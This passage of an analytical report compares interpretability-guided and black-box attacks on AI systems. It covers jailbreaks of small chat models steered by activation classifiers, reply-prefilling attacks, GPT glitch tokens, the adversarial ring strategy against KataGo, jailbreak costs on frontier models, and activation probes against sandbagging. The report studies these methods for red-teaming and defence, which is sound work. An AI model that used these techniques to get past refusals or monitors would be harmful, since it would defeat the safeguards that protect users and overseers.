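The times don't include building the tool, but using it would easily make up for that. If the tool took one person 80 hours to build, saving 7 minutes per failure would make up for that time after 686 failures. The contractors used it to produce about 3,000 failures for the training data alone.

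### Three internal signals in chat models

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and an attack that gets around the refusal is called a jailbreak. The standard gradient attack, published in 2023, adds text to a request and repeatedly revises that text to make the model more likely to comply. It scores each revision using only the model's output. *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models* (Winninger, Addad and Kapusta, 2025) uses the same general kind of search but guides it with signals from inside the model.

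They tried three signals. One was a simple classifier that they trained to tell from the model's activations whether a request was harmful. Another was a direction associated with refusal, like the one in Sharkey and colleagues' example. The third came from a few attention heads that seemed to contribute most to refusals. The table gives the share of harmful requests on which each attack succeeded:

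| Model | Classifier on activations | Direction | Attention heads | Standard gradient attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 88% | 53% | 14% | 6% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 80% | 40% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 84% | 54% | 34% | 53% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 91% | 95% | 94% | 85% | 12% |

The attack guided by the classifier beat the standard attack on all four models. The attack guided by attention heads did much worse than the classifier-guided one on the two Llama models and Gemma. It seems to have done well on Qwen, but randomly chosen heads gave similar results there, so knowing which heads mattered didn't help.

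The classifier is crude because it indicates only whether the model treats a request as harmful, not how the model decides. The attention heads are closer to a circuit, but the researchers had only a list of heads, without a full account of how they work together. The experiment therefore tests the kind of information that circuit analysis produces, not an attack derived from a complete circuit.

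Redundancy may explain why the heads were a poor guide. In these models, switching off a single head did not stop a refusal, which suggests that other heads compensate, as in GPT-2. The researchers' three methods for identifying the important heads also gave different results. The classifier avoids this problem because its input is activations to which all the earlier heads have contributed, so the attacker doesn't need to know which heads matter.

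Even the classifier's signal was unreliable when the attack used it at only one point. When the researchers made a request look harmless partway through Llama 3.2 1B, later layers reversed the change and the model refused every time. The attack worked consistently only when it also targeted later stages of the computation.

How the search used each signal may matter as much as the signal itself. In theory, the classifier and the direction contain nearly the same information, and Winninger and colleagues found that the trained classifier relied on almost the same direction. Yet on Llama 3.2 1B, the classifier attack succeeded 88% of the time and the direction attack 53%. The researchers suspect that they chose a poor way of using the direction. The heads' failure may also be partly due to the method, which the researchers call naive.

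### Unequal attempts and a missing rival

All four models have at most 3 billion parameters, far fewer than commercial chat models, and none had a separate filter checking requests and answers. Larger models may represent harmful requests differently, so these percentages are a poor guide to how well the attacks would work against them.

The number of attempts also varied between columns. The figures for attention heads count several attempts per request, so their single-attempt success rate is lower. The standard attack's 53% on Gemma counts success within ten attempts, and its single-attempt rate was 20%. The classifier's lead on Gemma may therefore be larger than it looks, and the heads may not have done worse than the standard attack. On Llama 3.2 3B, the standard attack's 0% comes from only 24 attempts, so the true rate could be as high as about 12%.

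Winninger and colleagues also changed the search. Their version kept many candidates and switched to another when progress stalled. The standard attack they ran also stored past candidates, but the two searches weren't identical, so some of the difference in success may not be due to internal signals. In one 16-second run, their search produced 160 candidates, and 92 of them worked. The candidate that scored best on the internal signal failed, so trying many candidates helped.

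The internal signal only approximates what the attacker wants. A search can make a request look harmless by changing its subject. For example, when the added text was long, Llama answered most requests about bombs with recipes for cakes with an "explosion" of flavours. The researchers used a language model as judge and checked ambiguous answers by hand, so the success rates should exclude most such answers.

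The most important omission is a black-box attack. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Front-Door Adjustment for Robust Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs*, include several in their tests of four larger models. This table compares the standard gradient attack with whichever attack did best on each model among those that only rewrite or add to the request and need no access to the model's internals:

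| Model | Standard gradient attack | Best attack without internal access |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 32.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32.5% | 50.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 69.8% | 73.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 73.0% | 64.3% |

Picking the best of several attacks after seeing the results makes black-box attacks look stronger than they are. But an attack that beats the standard gradient attack doesn't necessarily beat every attack that uses less information. A black-box attack might have done much better than 6% on Llama 3.2 1B, which would make the classifier's real advantage smaller.

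The main method Zhou and colleagues propose succeeded on more than 99% of requests, but it alters the model's weights, so it isn't an adversarial example. Someone who can edit the weights also has many other ways to remove a refusal.

Their prompt-selection test is more informative here. They used Llama 2 7B to select the most promising requests from a pool of rewordings, then tried those on the 13B and 70B models without using the larger models' internals. Random rewordings succeeded 22.5% of the time on average. Choosing rewordings that had worked on the 7B model raised this to 44.2%, and choosing them by the 7B model's internal features raised it to 54.9%. Because the candidates came from the same pool, this is fairly good evidence that the features contain useful information that the 7B model's answers don't. However, the test covers only one family of models, and the selection depends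 on features rather than a circuit.

Attacks built around one model's internals may be of little use against others. When Winninger and colleagues tested their attacks on models other than the ones they were built for, the attacks never succeeded in half of the 12 combinations of source and target model. The highest success rate was 33%, for attacks carried from Llama 3.2 1B to Qwen. Attacks from the other two models succeeded on Qwen 13% and 6% of the time, no real improvement on the 12% of harmful requests that Qwen answers without any attack.

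### A baseline that moves

Researchers often measure new attacks against the 2023 gradient attack, but its reported success rates vary widely. *Sockpuppetting* (Dotsinski and Eustratiadis, 2026) collects the rates that different papers report for it on Llama 2 7B, using the same set of harmful requests: 88%, 68%, 43%, 33% and 23.7%. A new attack with a 60% success rate would beat three of these figures and fall short of the other two.

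Dotsinski and Eustratiadis think the attack's randomness explains much of this. Their own version of the standard attack did little better than no attack on two of three newer models. They suggest that it may have stopped searching too early and that developers may have trained newer models to resist this attack. They warn that their improvements are relative to that low baseline. The 6% on Llama 3.2 1B calls for the same caution, since a differently tuned version might have done better.

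Their results also include a much simpler attack, in which the attacker writes the opening of the model's reply and needs no gradients. Trying three such openings succeeded on 90% of requests with Llama 3.1 8B and 99% with Qwen3 8B, but only 22% with Gemma 7B. The whole experiment took about 7 hours of computation on one high-end processor, compared with about 64 for their gradient attack. The attack needs more than black-box access but no knowledge of the model's internals, and many commercial services don't let users write any part of the model's reply.

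Gradient search can also improve a lot without interpreting the model. The usual approach follows one promising candidate for a long time. In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) instead ran several short searches and continued only the best. On Llama 2 7B, this raised the standard attack's success rate from 43.7% to 78.7% with the same total number of search steps and a shorter running time.

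The change also helped two improved versions of the attack, raising their success from 29.8% to 66.8% and from 64.3% to 82.7%. Xiao and colleagues needed to know how well each candidate worked on each request, but nothing about how the model produces a refusal. Better search added 35 points, more than the 31 points by which the classifier beat the standard attack on Gemma. The two studies used different models and requests, so we can't compare these gains directly, but they suggest that a stronger search might have closed much of the gap on Gemma.

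### Costs left out of the accounts

An attack guided by internal signals can look very fast if its preparation time isn't counted. Winninger and colleagues reported attack times of about 20 seconds for Llama 3.2 1B and 4 minutes for Gemma, excluding the time needed to train the classifier that guided the attacks. Training took about 15 minutes on average, after which the classifier could guide any number of attacks on the same model.

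The paper reports inconsistent times for the standard attack on Llama 3.2 1B, listing 5,610 minutes in one place and 94 minutes per attempt in another. The larger figure is almost certainly in seconds, since 94 minutes is 5,640 seconds. At 94 minutes per attempt and 13 successes in 245 attempts, one success took about 30 hours on average.

Including the classifier's training would hardly change the comparison. Even on Qwen, where the standard attack did best, it needed about 43 minutes per success, so the first success would save more time than the 15 minutes of preparation took. The human work is harder to count. The researchers wrote matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests and chose among many configurations. They also relied on earlier research showing that a single direction can separate harmful from harmless requests. Finding the right attention heads took more analysis, and the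 resulting attack worked less well.

Leaving out preparation time matters more in Zhou and colleagues' comparison. They report 2.4 seconds per request for their weight-editing method, about 45 seconds for a black-box attack and about 340 for the standard gradient attack. They state that the 2.4 seconds excludes identifying the features and editing the weights, and that the times come from different hardware. If that preparation took a day of computation, the method would need 256 requests to become faster overall than the gradient attack and about 2,030 to become faster than the black-box attack, ignoring differences in success. On the benchmark's 510 requests, it would therefore take less total time than the gradient attack but more than the black-box attack.

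Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, propose a measure that takes some of the effort into account. Each additional call to the target gives its operator another chance to notice the attack, so they reduce the credit for a success that took many calls. If an attack made $K$ calls after the first, and $N$ is the most it could have made, a success counts as

$$1-0.2\left(\frac{K}{N}\right)^2.$$

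A success on the first call counts in full, and one that used every permitted call counts as 0.8. Failures count as zero. The table shows success rates before and after this discount:

| Model | Standard gradient attack | Repeated rewriting | Single rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 54.0% → 45.3% | 17.0% → 13.6% | 16.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.0% → 39.0% | 31.0% → 24.8% | 25.0% |
| Zephyr 7B | 53.0% → 45.1% | 60.0% → 48.0% | 60.8% |

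The gradient attack loses 7.0 to 8.7 percentage points but remains well ahead on Vicuna and Mistral. On Zephyr, a single rewrite beat it even without that loss.

The measure seems to set each attack's penalty relative to that attack's own limit, so an attack can use far more calls and receive a smaller penalty. Repeated rewriting could make at most 20 calls, but it lost exactly a fifth of its score on every model, the largest possible penalty. The gradient attack had a limit of 250 steps and lost only 15% or 16%. With a shared limit of 250, 20 calls would reduce the value of a success by about 0.1%.

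Counting calls also favors some attacks over others. Each step of a gradient attack runs the model on many candidates but counts as one call. An attacker with the weights can run these steps on their own computer, where the operator of a deployed system can't see them, and send only the finished prompt. Menon and Cheng count only the calls made for each request, so they leave out the preparation for an interpretability-based attack. A circuit-derived prompt that worked immediately would get a perfect score even if finding the circuit had taken a year.

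### Explaining attacks after a search has found them

Internal analysis can also start from a known attack, as García-Carrasco and colleagues did with wrong acronyms. In July 2026, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues, in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, applied something close to circuit analysis to 30 known attack prompts on Llama 2 7B. They graphed the internal features that influenced the model's answer to each prompt and to a harmless counterpart, and measured how the two graphs differed.

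Of the four measures, only the amount of change in the strongest paths through the graph was clearly related to whether an attack succeeded, with a correlation of 0.46. But only four of the 30 attacks succeeded, so one or two different outcomes could have changed this result considerably. Some of the harmless prompts were also about a completely different subject from the attack, which would change the graph whether or not the attack worked.

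The researchers then switched off the three features that seemed most important in each of the four successful attacks, and all four still worked. Wagle and colleagues conclude that the attacks probably depend on many parts of the model at once. That would also help explain why a few attention heads were a poor guide for Winninger and colleagues.

Broader directions did better in *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers had language models write roughly two million short stories in matched pairs, one illustrating a concept such as honesty and the other its opposite. They then computed a direction for each of 1,036 pairs of concepts from a model's activations on these stories. The stories cost about $500 to generate, and the researchers used them with six models.

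They then ran a faster version of the gradient attack and looked at how the text it added changed the model's activations just before the reply. The text looked like gibberish, but it moved the activations towards concepts such as generating harmful content and disclosing secrets. On Qwen3 8B, one of the three largest shifts was towards carrying out a request written in code. This partly explains the attack, though a shift along one direction may instead reflect a related concept.

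Pushing the activations back along these directions weakened the attacks. The average harmfulness score for Qwen3 8B fell from 0.527 to 0.079. Equally strong pushes in random directions reduced it to 0.377, so about a third of the improvement might have come from simply disturbing the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the score fell from 0.340 to 0.201, while random pushes lowered it only to 0.332. With the correction applied, the models refused at most 0.6% of harmless requests on safety grounds.

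The gradient search found these attacks before anyone looked at the concepts, so the concept directions helped to defend against the attacks but not to discover them. The defence may work less well against an attacker who knows about it. Scherbakov and colleagues weakened attacks that had been optimised against the uncorrected model, but an attacker with the weights could rerun the search on the corrected model.

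## How failures of deployed systems were found

Researchers decide what each attacker may see in an experiment, but when someone finds a failure in a deployed system, researchers have to establish afterwards what that person knew. The clearest case in which a model's internals led to the discovery concerns GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020.

### Strings that GPT-3 could not repeat

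A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. Training tends to give tokens with related meanings similar embeddings. *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) describes sorting the 50,257 tokens that GPT-2 and GPT-3 share into groups with similar embeddings. The researchers were building a tool that uses gradients to find prompts for a chosen completion, and they wanted to check whether the groups made sense rather than to find failures.

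The researchers looked up the token nearest the centre of each group of tokens, expecting a typical member. They kept getting the same few odd strings, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint", which lay near the centre of the whole vocabulary. They learned little from a web search, so they asked ChatGPT. When they told it to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". An older version of GPT-3 replied that it couldn't hear them, spelled out unrelated words or insulted them.

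The likely explanation is that OpenAI built the vocabulary from raw web text, including game logs, Reddit usernames and backend text from online shops, but trained the models on more carefully chosen text, in which these strings hardly ever appeared. People now call them glitch tokens.

Rumbelow and Watkins got the idea from the embeddings, but they compiled most of their list by brute force. They asked GPT-3 to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens. This left a few thousand suspect tokens, which they gave to ChatGPT in lists of 50. They ended up with 374 problem tokens. About 133 were "truly weird", and the other 241 were mostly pieces of familiar words, such as "ignty", which ChatGPT repeated as "sovereignty".

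Anyone with the published vocabulary could have run the same test without looking at an embedding. Testing the whole vocabulary would take 28 hours at two seconds per prompt, the speed of GPT-2 small on a laptop in the name-prediction tests. As far as Rumbelow and Watkins knew, nobody had documented the failure in the years since GPT-2 and GPT-3 came out, even though testing a program on every symbol it accepts is a fairly obvious thing to try. That is better evidence that the idea was hard to think of than any available for the repeated name in GPT-2.

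Closeness to the centre was a less dependable clue than it first seemed. In their follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), Rumbelow and Watkins report that glitch tokens lie near the centre in GPT-2 small and GPT-J, an open model with the same vocabulary, but as far from it as possible in GPT-2 XL. A search near the centre of GPT-2 XL would have found the ordinary words "It", "That" and "There". The models also differ in how often they fail to repeat glitch tokens. Given three examples of the task, GPT-2 XL repeated 51% of a list of 85, compared with about 20% for the other two.

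### Ranking tokens by their weights

*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) describes a method for finding untrained tokens across different models. Land and Bartolo start from vocabulary entries that training almost certainly never used, and rank the other tokens by how closely their weights resemble those of the unused entries. They don't use the centre of the vocabulary as the reference point because its position relative to the untrained tokens varies from model to model. For some models, they rank tokens by the size of the embedding instead. They then ask the model to repeat the most suspicious 2% of tokens and count those it fails to repeat.

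To see how much this shortlist misses, they also tested every token of OLMo, an open model with a vocabulary of about 50,000. They confirmed 191 under-trained tokens, of which the shortlist contained 175, so it missed 8%. Testing only the shortlist took 98% fewer prompts, or about six tokens tested for each one confirmed, compared with about 260 for the full vocabulary.

That saving is useful to a developer checking many models, or large ones priced per prompt, but it hardly matters for one small model. Enumeration becomes impractical when a failure depends on a combination of tokens, as with the hidden three-token trigger in the theoretical example. It also requires more prompts as the number of tasks grows. A model might fail at tasks other than repeating a string, and testing each token on a hundred tasks would take five million prompts.

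The ranking only finds individual tokens that were undertrained, though, so it would miss two well-trained tokens that cause trouble only together. It also doesn't involve analyzing a circuit. It shows which tokens are likely to fail, but not why one of them came back as "distribute" and another as an insult.

### The ring that beats KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo is the strongest Go program that anyone can download, and it plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent that beat KataGo almost every time.

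The adversary began with random weights and learned by playing a fixed copy of KataGo. To plan its moves, it could run KataGo's network on any position and see how likely each reply was. It had no access to the network's weights or gradients, so this was a black-box search in this report's terms, although the adversary had more information than a normal opponent. The researchers first trained it against earlier versions of KataGo, which its developer publishes, because they were easier to beat.

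The first adversary exploited the rules by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, meaning that KataGo played straight from its network without looking ahead. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. After the researchers added a rule against early passing, this adversary lost all 1,000 games.

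They repeated the training against the repaired program and got something stranger. The new adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones and then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo usually puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The table shows how often the adversary won as KataGo examined more positions before each move:

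| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None (with the rule against passing) | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 positions (with the rule) | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 4,096 positions (without the rule) | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million positions | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million positions | 72% | 50 |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching 10 million takes more than an hour per move on good home hardware. The adversary, however, plays so badly that amateurs beat it.

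This search took 2,223 days of graphics-processor time, or about six years on a single processor, which was 14% of the computation used for KataGo. Methods that needed less computation had failed. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019 without, as far as the researchers knew, anyone exploiting the weakness, and several simple strategies that the researchers wrote by hand did poorly against the repaired program. Black-box search found a serious failure that ordinary use had missed, but only after a great deal of computation.

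### What the network's activations showed

Wang, Gleave and colleagues examined KataGo's internals only after they had found the attack. They took positions containing a ring of stones and broke the ring by changing or moving one or two stones, without altering the best move or the state of the other groups. KataGo's evaluation often changed dramatically. They then compared the network's activations on each original position and its altered version.

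Two or three of the 256 channels in the 26th layer of KataGo's network stood out. Each channel is a grid with one number for each point on the board. The same channels differed between the original KataGo and a later version trained on ring positions. As a control, the researchers moved a stone in a position where the ring was already broken, and the channels behaved normally. The channels seem to respond to the ring itself, not to any small change on the board.

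This shows where the misjudgment is visible, but not how it arises. The original and retrained networks began to diverge several layers earlier, and Wang, Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that the channels may not be the root cause. They suggest studying the channels further or making a targeted repair there.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, has a more complete explanation. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer mostly passes information between neighbouring points. A natural way for such a network to count the empty points around a group is to add them up as messages travel along the stones. This gives the right total for a branching group, but on a ring the messages can keep going round, so the network may count the same points several times and rate the group as safe. Large rings are rare in normal play, so training would seldom penalise the mistake.

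In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested part of this idea by building a strong Go program around a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. It lost 78% of its games to an adversary that also used a ring. They conclude that convolution isn't the cause and suggest self-play, training a program against itself, as a likely one. A faulty count could still be involved, since a transformer that rarely sees rings could learn one too. Researchers would have to trace the calculation in both networks to find out.

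### Repairs that did not last

From December 2022, Wu repaired KataGo by starting about 0.08% of its training games from ring positions he had chosen by hand. Within months, the original adversary was losing nearly every game. The researchers then trained the adversary for another 1,155 processor days, after which it won 47% of games against a retrained KataGo that examined 4,096 positions per move. The adversary still used a ring, but in a different part of the board.

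Tseng and colleagues went on to attack later versions and two other defences. These are some of their results:

| Defence | What the new adversary does | Positions KataGo examines per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 version | Gets KataGo to give away two stones, no ring | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 version | Captures a larger, longer ring | 65,536 | 56% |
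| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | Captures a long ring, leaving many of its own stones exposed | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | Captures a ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Captures a ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary in the third row won 81% of games, but only 4% when the program examined 4,096 positions. Attackers still needed much less computation than defenders. The third-row adversary used less than 5% of the computation used to train its target, and the first-row adversary used 6%.

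To a person, the rings are all much the same, so anyone who can deal with one can deal with the others. The retrained programs seem to have learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning the general rule. An explanation of the network might be most useful here, because someone who knew which calculation goes wrong could check whether training had corrected it or had only taught the network exceptions. Knowing about the channels in layer 26 isn't enough to check this.

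An explanation might also have shortened the original search, but nobody has tested this on KataGo. Access to the target's activations sped up the search in Casper and colleagues' simulated football experiments.

### Hours and dollars for chat models

Public reports on chat models contain more information about how much effort testers spent than about how they got their ideas. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that works with leading developers. Its testers found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, for every system they examined.

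The time needed to break a system varied widely. The report compares two leading systems released six months apart, both tested on requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, while breaking the second took more than seven hours and a new attack. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk given at the end of 2025, Davies (2025), who works at the institute, reported a similar range in a comparison of topics, with about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

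More capable models aren't automatically harder to break. The institute and the company Gray Swan AI ran a public contest in which people attacked AI agents. The institute then reused successful attacks to compare models. Models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted the attacks. The institute thinks the effort developers put into safeguards matters much more.

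By 2026 the best safeguards had improved further. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit research institute FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. The cost varied more than a hundredfold between models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood everything the testers tried, with no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000, while the testers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, describes automated attacks on three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests. The models resisted most of them.

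A model that withstands one set of tests may still fail another. According to a summary by the security company Penligent of the document OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing up to the launch, some within hours. Its testers had extensive grey-box access, which ordinary users don't have. This may be one reason they succeeded where FAR.AI's testers did not, although the two groups also had different budgets and goals. In February 2026, the institute had also announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

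These times give a rough idea of how useful interpretability would have to be to an attacker. Suppose an attacker could spend a month, or 160 working hours, studying a model's internals, and that this made every later jailbreak effortless. If each jailbreak otherwise takes seven hours, the study breaks even after 23 jailbreaks. For the system that was jailbroken in 10 minutes, it would break even after 960. An attacker with a universal jailbreak may not need another until the developer fixes the first.

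The comparison changes if black-box search becomes very slow or fails altogether. Closed models are closest to that point, but outside attackers can't study their internals.

### Who can look inside

Some developers of closed models now routinely look inside them to catch misuse. OpenAI added classifiers to GPT-5.6's safeguards that use the model's activations to detect signs of cyber abuse. In the same round of improvements, it extended its defences to cover universal jailbreaks that it had found through automated red-teaming.

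OpenAI's evidence that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, was more secure also comes from the model's behaviour. On OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI cites offline tests and attacks by internal and external testers to support its broader claim that Astra resists jailbreaks better. Figures like these measure whether a repair worked. Judging what interpretability adds to finding failures would require developers to report which failures it exposed after ordinary tests had missed them.

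A model that sandbags, or deliberately does badly on a test, may give the same answers as one that lacks the skill. The UK AI Security Institute compared monitors that read a model's answers and reasoning with classifiers trained on its activations. In small models told to underperform, the classifiers worked well at every level of difficulty, while the monitors became less accurate as tasks got harder. Both methods became less accurate on a larger model doing a complex task with tools.

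The advantage in small models is real, but the researchers knew what they were looking for and could train the classifier on examples, much as in the controlled audits. To look for natural cases, the institute used a monitor that reads text to check more than 2,700 transcripts of earlier tests. It found no model reasoning about underperforming on purpose, but the institute adds that models might be doing so in ways this kind of monitor can't detect.

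Open weights give everyone the same access to a model that its developers have. Attackers could use this access to design inputs based on the model's internals, but they have little reason to, because altering the model is easier. The institute notes that basic techniques can remove an open model's trained refusals with few resources, and that whoever runs the model can switch off any separate monitor. Davies estimates that open models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

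An adversarial input is still useful against an open model that somebody else runs, such as one behind a customer-service program. The attacker can study the weights but can only send text to the deployed copy. The same input may also work against a different model.

### From open models to closed ones

Glitch tokens carried over from open to closed models unusually well. Rumbelow and Watkins could not have noticed the odd strings in GPT-3, because its embeddings weren't public. They found them in GPT-2 and GPT-J, then tried them on GPT-3 and ChatGPT, which behaved far more bizarrely. This worked because the models share a vocabulary. Land and Bartolo point out that the same method could be used on other closed models whose vocabulary matches that of an open one. The attacker must still test each candidate token, since a model trained on different text may have learned some of them properly.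 OpenAI can also respond, and ChatGPT appeared to have a fix within weeks.

The attack on KataGo transferred poorly at first. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Those win rates are higher than expected for such a weak player, but too low to be much of a threat. The adversary had learned to predict KataGo's replies, and the other programs often replied differently.

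People did far better with the same strategy. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned it by studying the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and he once won after giving it a nine-stone head start. He also beat Leela Zero. Other players have since used the ring strategy against several more programs, including FineArt, a closed system from Tencent.

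The expert could adjust to each opponent, which accounts for some of the difference. He could do so because he had a rule, to build a ring and surround it, while the adversary's play was suited to only one opponent. Further training made its play even narrower. After the adversary had learned to beat the repaired KataGo, its win rate against the original fell from 97.3% to 55.8%. An explanation of why an attack works might therefore be most valuable for attacking systems that the attacker can't examine. In this case, a person worked out the rule by watching games, without needing the activations.

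Attacks on text classifiers and chat models fall between these extremes. Gil and colleagues' imitation attack transferred fairly well to Google's Perspective, but Winninger and colleagues' attacks rarely worked on a second chat model.

### What the record leaves out

Counting how people found these failures would make internal knowledge look less useful than it may be, because most people who attack deployed systems don't have it. Suppose a share $s$ of all the effort spent on finding failures comes from people with access to a model's internals, and that access makes them $k$ times as productive. They will find a share

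$$\frac{sk}{sk+1-s}$$

of the failures. If they provide 1% of the effort and are ten times as productive, they find about 9%. Somebody who looked only at the record would see ten failures found from outside for every one found from inside, and might conclude that looking inside hardly helps.

Selective publication further distorts the count. Outsiders who break a famous model have strong reason to announce it, while a developer that finds a weakness before release can fix it without telling anyone. There is also some bias in the other direction, because a failure discovered through an unusual pattern in the embeddings makes a better story than one found by testing every token.

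KataGo seems to avoid the problem, because its weights are public and the researchers could have used them. They chose not to, to imitate an attacker who can run a program but can't inspect its internals. For the same reason, they started the adversary from random weights instead of copying KataGo's. Their success shows that a long search without the weights was enough to find the ring, but not how long the search would have taken with them.
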